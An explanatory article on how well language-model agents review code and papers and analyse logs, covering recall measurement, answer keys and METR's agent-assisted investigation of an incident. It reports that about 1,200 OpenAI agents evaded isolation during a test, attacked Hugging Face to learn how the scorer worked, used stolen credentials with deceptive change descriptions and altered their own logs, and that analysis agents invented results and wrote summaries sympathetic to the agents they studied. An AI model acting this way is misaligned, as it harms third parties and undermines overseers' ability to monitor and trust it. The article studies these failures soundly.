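# How reliable are language-model agents at reviewing and analysing research, and how can their work be checked?

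## What does it mean for an agent to miss a finding?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a file editor, in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. Researchers now use agents to write and run analysis code, search datasets and logs, review code, and draft results. An analysis agent is an agent asked to search, classify or summarise such material and report what it found. A reviewer is any model, agent or person asked to find faults in work already done.

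### One project, from raw data to a number

A small project in political science involved most of these jobs. In January 2026 Andy Hall of Stanford had Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, extend a 2020 paper he had co-written on whether posting a ballot to every voter favours one party or raises turnout. The agent downloaded the original data and code, translated the code from Stata to Python and reproduced the published estimates exactly. It then collected county election results for 2020, 2022 and 2024, worked out when each California county had adopted the new voting scheme, reran the regressions and wrote a paper. Its main estimate was 0.003, a gain of 0.3 percentage points in the Democratic vote share.

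Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then rebuilt the extension by hand. Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that the agent had the right adoption date for 29 of 30 counties. It had failed to collect several governor and Senate races in Utah and Washington, and it had kept poor records of how it gathered the data. These errors had little effect on the result, as Straus's own estimate was 0.004. The definition of "universal mail voting" mattered more. California began sending every voter a ballot in 2020 under a separate state law, and when Straus coded all its counties that way, the estimate rose to 0.009. Whether the agent's coding was an error depends on which definition is used, and no test of the code could settle that.

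A missed finding, also called a false negative, is a real fault or event in the reviewed material that the reviewer did not report. Making an error is a different failure from not reporting one when asked to look, and a model that rarely does one may still often do the other. Claude Code made mistakes in this project, but these were not missed findings, because nobody had asked it to look for mistakes.

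*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how often a reviewer missed defective programs and how often it blocked correct ones. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote two solutions to each of 540 short programming problems. Of the 1,080 solutions, 110 passed the tests the model had seen but failed a set it had not. A model from another company, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reviewed these defective programs and a sample of the correct ones in eight independent readings, each done without seeing the earlier ones. The reviewer blocked 30.0% of the defective programs in at least one reading, a measure called union recall. It also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs in at least one reading.

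Dong lists three jobs a scientist might give such a reviewer, and Straus did all three: checking the code, checking that a reported result follows from the code, and checking the data that the analysis starts from. Checking a result often means rerunning published code and comparing the numbers. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI-assisted workflow to do this for whole papers. A matching number is evidence only about the steps that someone reran. For example, Claude Code matched the 2020 estimates exactly, but that was no evidence that it would include all the races in its later work, and it left some out.

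### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose a project contains 1,000 functions, of which 50 are defective. A reviewer reads them all, catches 60% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 caught | 20 missed | 50 |
| Sound | 190 false alarms | 760 rightly passed | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

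Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of the real faults present that the reviewer reported: 30 of 50, or 60%. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flagged: 190 of 950, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real faults: 30 of 220, or about 14%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

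The reviewer in this example is invented, but its rates are close to measured ones. In Dong's study of scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones in a single reading when the task was framed around one step of a larger problem. Anyone checking such a reviewer's flags on the 1,000 functions would open about six correct functions for every defective one, and at some point people stop reading the flags. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

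Precision depends strongly on how many faults there are to find. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were defective, the same reviewer would catch 300 and raise 100 false alarms. Its precision would be 75% and its F1 0.67, though its ability to tell good code from bad would be unchanged. This matters because the designers of many benchmarks choose the proportion of faulty items. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 faulty hardware designs, each paired with a correct version, so half the designs were faulty. The problem is well known in medical research. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that investigators who choose the ratio of patients to healthy controls cannot measure precision directly from their own data.

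Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. The example reviewer scores 79%, while a reviewer that flagged nothing would score 95% despite missing every fault. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, rejects accuracy for this reason, reports recall instead, and treats false alarms separately.

Two differences in how studies count results can mislead readers who compare them. Most studies treat a defective item as the "positive" case, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats a correct one as positive, so its "false negatives" are correct programs that the model rejected. Studies also differ on what counts as finding a defect. In the main results of Mahmud, a model only has to call a buggy design buggy. A separate check of the explanations found that Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but named the real defect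 in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of its correct verdicts on buggy designs were probably luck.

### Where the answer key comes from

For each of these counts, investigators must score the reviewer against ground truth, an independent record of which faults are real. How they build that record can change the measured recall substantially.

#### Hidden tests

For code, investigators can hold back a set of automatic tests, run every program against it and label the failures defective, without relying on any model's opinion. But the label means only that the program failed those particular tests, which may themselves be wrong. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists review the 65 test problems of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the benchmark to reject correct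 solutions, often because the test required a convention, such as a sign or an index base, that the problem had not specified. After the repairs, the scores of twelve models on SciCode's subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%.

In a study of reviewers, a test that is too strict labels some correct programs as faulty. A reviewer that rightly passes one of them is recorded as missing a fault, so its measured recall is too low. Dong used the original SciCode tests and acknowledges that some of the "defective" programs may have been correct. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These designs accounted for half of all apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

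Tests can also be too weak. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of model-written code for 212 commits (saved changes to a project's files), which found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. If the hidden tests miss a fault, the code is recorded as correct, and a reviewer that spots the fault is marked as raising a false alarm. The choice of programs also affects measured recall. All 110 of Dong's defective short programs had already passed the visible tests, so the reviewer never faced the easy bugs. Its recall on everything a model gets wrong might well be higher.

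#### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error planted on purpose, so the investigators know where it is. Planted errors are often too easy to find. Mahmud compared them with real ones on the same 42 designs, with twelve models giving 504 verdicts on each set. The models missed 9 of the planted faults and 28 of the real ones, while rejecting the correct versions at nearly the same rate (21% and 22%). Mahmud suggests that a planted fault, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug from a code-writing model is part of code generated to look right. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where studies that recruit the sickest patients and the healthiest controls overstate how well a test works on everyone in between.

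A reviewer's recall on planted faults depends on the mixture of faults chosen for the test, so no single figure is its true recall. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports on one model reviewer that found 11 of 27 seeded defects, a recall of 41%. It caught 5 of 6 errors in naming the reporting framework but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions. Excluding the style breaches raises its recall to 56%.

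The clean items need as much care as the faulty ones. For a study of reported results, Dong built 74 packages meant to be free of faults, and the reviewing model flagged 12. A check of each flag showed that 8 pointed to real defects introduced by accident during construction, and only 4 were the model's mistakes.

#### Faults confirmed by authors or experts

Real errors that a paper's own authors have admitted make very reliable labels. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 such errors from 83 papers in a benchmark called SPOT. They started with withdrawn papers and comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published work. They kept only errors that were visible within the paper itself and that its authors had acknowledged, and they removed some of the duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the set. SPOT therefore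 contains only errors that somebody had already noticed and nobody disputed, and it excludes mistakes in unpublished analysis code. It is hard to say whether recall on SPOT overstates or understates recall on the faults a research team worries about in its own work.

Son and colleagues also treat their list as complete, so anything else a model reports counts as a false positive. They argue from case studies that a real error outside the list is highly unlikely. That is a strong assumption, since 76 of the 83 papers have exactly one listed error. Any real errors missing from the list that a model reported would make its true precision higher than the reported figure. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

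*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses only SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, and reports that a single model call would catch more than half of them. It compares this with the 21.1% that Son and colleagues measured across all types of error. Given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. Models have improved since 2025, but part of the difference between the 2026 result and the 21.1% comes from the choice of errors.

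Experts can also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work they are checking. Straus at first got the thirtieth county wrong in the same way as Claude Code, and corrected it only after reading a press release. Without it, the audit would have recorded 30 out of 30.

#### Pooled findings

When no answer key exists, investigators can pool the faults that several reviewers reported, have a person remove the false reports, and treat the rest as the full set. Stone did this for a software team that sent each piece of work to between two and four models, which produced 154 confirmed issues. Faults that every model missed are not among the 154, so each model's measured recall is an upper bound on its true recall, as Stone acknowledges. A Claude model had also helped draft the answer keys used to score Claude models. Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias, in which the test under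 study forms part of the standard it is judged against and so tends to look better than it is.

Pooling can also hurt a system or reviewer that is evaluated after the pool is built. Researchers have long used pooling to evaluate search engines, and *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that most scoring treats a document that no assessor read as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the effect by taking each family of search systems in turn and removing the documents that only that family had contributed. Ten pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking on one collection, and none did on another. A new reviewer's unusual but correct finding would likewise be counted as wrong unless someone goes back and checks it.

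The overlap between reviewers' findings gives some idea of how much they all missed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes capture-recapture models, which software engineers borrowed to estimate this. If most faults appear on only one inspector's list, many more probably remain, and if the lists largely agree, few do. In Stone's data, 87 of the 154 issues were each found by only one model, which suggests that all the models missed a fair number of others. But a usable estimate needs at least four inspectors, and each piece of work in Stone's data had at most four.

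Agreement among models cannot replace the person who weeds out false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, even though some had explicit instructions to attack the claim.

In everyday use there is often no answer key. Someone checks only the items the agent flagged, which gives a fair estimate of precision but no estimate of recall, because the findings the agent missed are all among the unchecked items.

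### What a recall figure needs beside it

A reviewer that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. A change in the prompt's wording can move a model from flagging too much to flagging nothing. *BugScope* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 flagged 11 possible divisions by zero in a piece of code, 10 of them false. When told to report a bug only on explicit evidence that the divisor could be zero, the model reported nothing.

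The rule for counting a flag can change which of two models has the higher recall. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the short programs, with eight readings each. When only findings that the model graded as blocking counted, Terra had a recall of 30.0% at a false-positive rate of 16.0%, and Sonnet had a recall of about 4% at a false-positive rate of 3.3%. When any finding counted, Sonnet had the higher recall, 59.1% at a false-positive rate of 34.0%, compared with Terra's 34.5% at 19.3%. Sonnet had reported many findings that it did not grade as blocking. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, so neither pair of figures shows which is the better reviewer.

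Recall is an average over different kinds of fault, so an agent can miss every fault of one kind and still have respectable recall and false-positive rates. In Dong's study of data tables, Terra flagged 46.4% of the faulty tables and only 2.9% of the clean ones. But it flagged none of the 20 faulty tables that contained duplicated rows, and none of the 20 in which the column of values to be predicted had been shuffled.

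## What went wrong when real investigations were handed to agents?

A real investigation has no answer key, so the people who delegate one may never learn what the agents missed. In August 2026 three researchers delegated most of a large investigation to agents. They published their findings, along with the errors they had caught, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

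In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The team worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end, its evidence consisted of a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which broke down into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded the actions and reasoning of a single agent, and many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

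At a conservative estimate of one million tokens per transcript, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65,000 hours to read them all. That is more than 30 working years. The team instead used analysis agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many of these agents managed sub-agents. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing for free, which METR estimates used about $400,000 in API credits.

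The team did much of the work in twelve sweeps, each of which searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections, listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.

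The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from two of the twelve sweeps, and for a third sweep they used examples from an earlier version instead. They found the agents' reports hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out.

The three also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, though an analysis agent had usually chosen the transcript passages. Reading those passages shows whether the agent described them correctly, but gives little idea of what it missed. The team also read some randomly chosen passages, but METR does not report recall for any of its sweeps.

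There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not notice any analysis agent lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

### The errors the team caught

#### Altered logs

Some of the agents under investigation had altered entries in their own logs, so parts of the transcripts did not show what had happened. An early sweep for deception did not detect this. The team found examples while following up on a deception sweep, and added a sweep for tampering during the third visit. Through that sweep and follow-up work, the team found at least 96 transcripts with altered entries, about 7% of the total. By then OpenAI had received several drafts of the report.

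The new sweep, too, missed several cases that the team knew of, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. METR thinks this happened mainly because the alterations were often complex and hard for the model to follow, and it expects the true number to be somewhat higher than 96.

The alterations the team found were crude. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the work, calls them easy-to-notice tests. A sweep is most likely to miss subtle alterations, so the crude cases are little evidence of how many subtle ones there were. The team looked for subtler alterations and found none. It also argues that if any agent had hidden its tampering completely, some less successful attempts should have turned up too. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same model having noticed those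 attempts.

Even a reader who makes no mistakes can miss a behaviour if the sample is small. On the first visit, the team's searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If a behaviour appears in 7% of transcripts, a random sample of 20 has nearly a one in four chance of missing it.

The count also depends on how strictly the model applies its instructions. The final estimate was that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other forms of cheating.

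#### False alarms in a search for something rare

Another sweep searched for agents that had considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten hits, of which between three and six were real. None of these agents warned anyone.

METR concludes that the agents very rarely even considered it. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests on a search that found little, and nobody measured how many cases the search missed. The tampering sweep used the same model and procedure, and it is known to have missed cases. Finding dozens of confirmed examples of a behaviour is much better evidence that it is common than finding almost none is evidence that it is rare.

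#### Missing data and invented differences

An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A chart drawn from part of the data can look as convincing as one drawn from all of it.

Another agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported several differences that did not exist. Such false alarms can take a lot of work to clear up, because someone has to go back to both sets to show that there is no difference. A third agent was asked to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up either, though it found some useful examples of conflict between agents.

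#### Summaries that took the agents' side

In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first one might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

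Neither analysis agent stated anything plainly false, so both accounts might have passed a check of their individual facts. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This kind of uncritical reading can also affect reviews of code and papers. The investigators worry that the anecdotes in their report may therefore be too charitable about the reasoning of the agents they studied, or may make those agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

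This is harder to deal with than random error. Reading more summaries helps when an analysis agent's mistakes are unrelated, because they partly cancel out, but when the summaries are all wrong in the same direction, reading more of them only makes the reader more confident in the wrong conclusion.

#### A search that found half of what was there

On the second visit the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much of the activity these covered, an analysis agent took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent matched 3 of these to transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and matched 6.

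The first search matched 3 of the 15 messages to their authors. Most of the authors were probably not in the 285 transcripts, so the other 12 messages were not all misses. But at least 6 could be matched, so the search's recall was at most 50%. When a search like this finds nothing, the author may be missing from the data or the search may have failed, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

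The difference affected the team's estimate of how complete its evidence was. The first search suggested the transcripts covered 20% of the attack-related messages, and the second suggested 40%. Fifteen messages is a very small sample, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some misses, it put the true share at roughly 30%. The team's transcripts had therefore covered a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

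#### Misreadings

Some mistakes happened because the material was difficult. The agents wrote to one another in compressed strings of abbreviations, and the investigators at first thought one recurring term meant a phase of a large project. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. In another case, the model was so unreliable at telling two kinds of message apart that the team merged them in its charts.

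The investigation's records also had gaps. The team could no longer recall what some early sweeps had looked for, and it lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages it quotes.

### Checking the agents against known answers

The most useful checks compared the agents' work with something that did not depend on a model's opinion. For the final report, the team repeated the message-tracing exercise with the larger set of transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random from the week of the incident and told an analysis agent to search exhaustively for the action that wrote each one, trying new methods if the first failed.

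The agent found the exact action for 93 of the 100. For six more it found the agent that had probably written the message, or had written a script that sent it, but not the action itself. It found no author for one. (The itemised table in the report adds up to 101, so one of its entries must be wrong.)

This check sampled messages from the board rather than from the transcripts, so it did not favour agents whose transcripts the team already had. Matches are easy to confirm because the action should contain the text of the message. If the analysis agent misses a match, the evidence looks less complete than it is, which is a safer error than making it look more complete.

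METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The rest was missing mainly because some transcripts ended early or lost a stretch when an agent's machine was reset. A separate estimate of the loss from resets, 3–4%, is consistent with these figures. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and about 86% to 97% for the second, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The sample also covers only the main message board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

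The second trace was far more successful than the first. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better instructions, because the transcripts were also much more complete, so there was more to find.

The team also tested its timeline. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so analysis agents helped write a script to estimate them. The script looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions in between evenly.

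The team tested the estimates by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and predicting each from the known times around it. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the truth, 90% within about a minute, and 99.8% within five minutes.

These numbers make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters. A hidden time usually had another known time close by, which made it easy to predict, but many of the actions the team wanted to date had no known time nearby. The worst prediction was about nine hours off.

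The team therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The script had read ten of the times directly, and those were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimates, and were correct to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but the true times came from OpenAI's own records, and half of them tested the step that was in doubt. METR still warns that some estimates may be hours off, particularly near the beginning or end of a transcript. Errors of a few minutes matter little in its charts of activity over several days, but they could undermine a claim that one agent discovered something shortly before another.

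The findings in the report therefore differ in how much they depend on a model's reading:

- The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a plain text search for the name of the message board.
- The figure of about 700 attackers comes from a sweep, so it depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol counted as taking part.
- The analysis of motives depends on the model most heavily. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack and reported that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators did not have time to inspect those classifications in detail.

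### Would people have done better?

METR believes a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors its analysis agents made. It also expects the human's reports would have been more useful, with confidence better matched to the evidence. But it says doing a similar investigation by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

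Both judgements seem right, as far as anyone can tell. The first assumes a researcher with years to spend on the transcripts. Nobody measured how many errors human analysts would make on a sample of the same material, and people who read logs for weeks also get tired and miss things. The investigators can judge the agents only by the errors they found, and they expect there are more. They got somewhat better results by revising the agents' instructions as they went, so some of the errors may have been avoidable even with the same model.

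The team's practical alternative to delegating was to read a small part of the evidence carefully. The report might then have had fewer errors in what it described, but tracing messages between hundreds of agents, which is how the team reconstructed most of the story, would have been very hard.

METR had already reported weaknesses in agents' judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents did very well where progress was easy to verify, such as in rewriting existing software, finding security vulnerabilities or making code run faster, and they completed projects of these kinds that would have taken human experts days or weeks. But their judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human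 experts. METR cited this finding in August to explain why delegating so much of the analysis was a limitation.

In the August investigation, the analysis agents eventually did well at matching messages to the actions that produced them, which is easy to verify. The investigation also involved summarising million-token transcripts. Checking whether such a summary is fair, or whether it left out the most important event, is much harder because doing so properly requires reading the transcript.

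### Two research questions, two rejections

Open-ended research leaves more to judgement than an investigation of logs, which has a record to go back to. Researchers must decide which experiments are worth running and when the evidence is strong enough to publish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work.

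One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for experiments, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one software bug by hand. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but they rejected both papers. The paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

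David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The personality traits the agent studied appeared to be hand-picked, one of its measures was weak and possibly circular, and the agent gave little justification for its small training set. The writing was so dense and heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

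In the other paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a huge leap and a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found no original positive contribution in the paper, and said irrelevant engineering details made it impossible to pick out what was important.

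None of these objections is about a wrong number. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the agents' code and logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents also provided a script to reproduce every result, but getting the same figures again would not show whether the traits were well chosen or whether the conclusion followed.

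Judging from the logs, the papers seem to have ended up this way because the agents stopped exploring early. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then decided to write up a negative result and never went back to look for a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

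Each agent could send its paper to a sub-agent that saw only the finished document and reviewed it as a conference referee would. These reviews warned the agents of problems. In fifteen rounds the sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same points as the human experts.

| Paper | Objection from the original author | Related point in the agent's own final review |
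|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make for the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed list of words may be measuring topic rather than verbosity |
| Personas | Little justification for the training data | With training data this harmless, finding no harmful behaviour is almost true by definition |
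| Tables | A few failed attempts do not support a general conclusion | Six hand-designed statistics cannot establish that there is no advantage |
| Tables | No original positive contribution | The work largely confirms what people already believed |

The reviewer found the main faults but listed them among many minor ones. The agents treated all the faults as about equally important, and responded to the most serious criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer was also milder than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject". One external AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports even though the other reviews were much more negative.

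The AI reviewer's record doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point too.

Two rejections are limited evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core research team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken far longer. A person with the same deadline might also have produced a weak paper.

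However, the graders mainly criticised the agents' poor choices, and it isn't clear that more time would have changed these, since both agents left so much of their budget unused. The researchers also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, Codex. That agent made better use of real data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

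The agents were better at catching false results than at judging weak ones. Sub-agents invented or misrepresented a result five times. The main agent, which had been specifically told to double-check their work, caught all five before they reached a final paper. The researchers found these cases by reading the logs, so the count excludes any false result that both they and the main agent missed.

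## How often do models miss errors in code and papers when asked to find them?

Researchers can measure what share of errors a model misses only in material whose faults they already know, so they could not measure it in those projects. Since 2025, several groups have assembled such material, ranging from six-line programs to whole papers with their code. In a single pass, capable models found between about a tenth and about four fifths of the known faults, depending on the model, the faults and the wording of the request.

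### Short programs that had passed their first tests

The lowest of these figures comes from Dong's study of short Python programs. In a single reading, GPT-5.6 Terra blocked an average of 10.7% of the 110 defective programs and let about 98 through. Dong does not report the false-positive rate for one reading, but the published ratio between gains in recall and gains in false alarms implies a rate of about 4.5%, or roughly 7 of the 150 correct programs.

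The problems came from two public collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A typical problem has a description of about 40 words and a reference solution of six lines. Terra received the description, the visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests that determined whether the program was correct. A finding counted only if Terra graded it as blocking.

The programs were short, but the visible tests had already filtered out those with easier bugs. Dong discarded the 60 programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that failed these tests, which left 110 faulty ones. At a catch rate of 10.7%, one reading by Terra would find about 12 of the 110. The tests and the reading together would therefore catch about 72 of the original 170, or 42%. The 10.7% measures what a reviewer adds after the tests have run. This is the relevant number for a team with a test suite, but it gives little indication of how well a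 reviewer would do on untested code.

The descriptions also often left the expected behaviour unclear. Three models read the 110 defective programs 20 times in total and never blocked 57 of them. Two model raters agreed that for 44 of those 57, the description did not make clear what the hidden test expected, so a careful reader might have had no grounds to object. This evidence is fairly weak because one rater was the agent that had run the study, and no person checked the ratings.

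Planted bugs were much easier to catch. Over eight readings, Terra blocked 90 of 92 programs in which Dong had planted a bug, compared with 33 of the 110 programs with natural bugs. It also blocked 11 of the 92 original programs. The planted and natural bugs came from different problems, which may explain some of the gap. But Mahmud compared both kinds of bug on the same hardware designs and found a smaller gap in the same direction.

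As in Mahmud's tests, the reviewer often blocked a defective program without naming the defect. Dong kept the full text of one reading, in which Terra commented on 9 of the 110 defective programs. Two model raters, whose ratings agreed only weakly, judged that Terra described the actual failure in 5 to 7 of those 9. Counting only these, that reading found about 5% of the defects.

Some of the false alarms might have been real bugs that the hidden tests missed. In a fresh set of eight readings, Terra blocked 20 of the 150 correct programs. Dong ran each of these programs and its reference solution on the inputs mentioned in Terra's findings. The outputs differed in 2 cases and agreed in 9. The other 9 findings gave no usable input, so it isn't clear whether they were right. These results show little sign that the false-positive rate is badly overstated.

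GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Terra, did better but still missed most of the defective programs. Set to reason at length, it blocked 32.7% of them in at least one of four readings, with a false-positive rate of 10.7%. Terra blocked about 21% in at least one of four readings, with a false-positive rate of about 11%.

#### Who measured this, and with what

Dong, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. Every reviewer in the study received its instructions from CrossAudit, which Dong presents as a shipped product. In CrossAudit, one company's model writes files into a git repository, another company's model reviews each commit, and blocked commits go back for revision. Dong does not say who built or owns CrossAudit, so readers cannot tell whether this is a developer testing their own product, though a recall of 10.7% would do little to promote it.

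A Claude agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, reviewed the reports. The recall and false-positive rates in the code studies are the most trustworthy results because they depend on running tests. The explanations of why the reviewers missed errors depend on models' judgement.

### Scientific code

Research code is harder to review because the reviewer has to know the science as well as the programming. To test review of such code, Dong used SciCode, which breaks 80 research problems from 16 fields into 338 steps. Each step is a function with numerical tests written by scientists. Haiku wrote every step three times, each time building on its own code for the earlier steps. Dong counted a program as defective if it failed the tests or ran out of time, and used a step only if at least one of the three attempts had passed.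 This gave 81 defective programs and 374 correct ones, of which Dong drew 150 at random.

SciCode has no visible tests, so nothing had filtered out the easy mistakes. The reviewer saw the problem, the scientific background, the function's header and the program. Terra and Haiku each read every program eight times.

In the first round, the task text opened with the whole research problem, though each program was meant to solve only one step. Terra blocked most of the programs, good and bad, and sometimes objected to correct code because it did not solve the whole problem. Dong then kept the programs the same but rewrote the task text to name the step's function as the thing to deliver. Dong also moved the whole problem to the end, marked it as context, and told the reviewer not to expect the earlier functions.

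| Reviewer, eight readings | What the task text asked for | Defective programs blocked | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One step | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole problem | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One step | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The new wording removed 49 of Terra's false alarms, but also 12 of its catches. Some of those 12 were probably not real catches, because a reviewer that objects to every program for solving only one step will also block defective programs, and the scoring gives it credit for each one. The loss of recall is also statistically uncertain, and Dong changed several parts of the text at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Wording can also raise recall, as it did when Dong added one instruction in the study of short programs.

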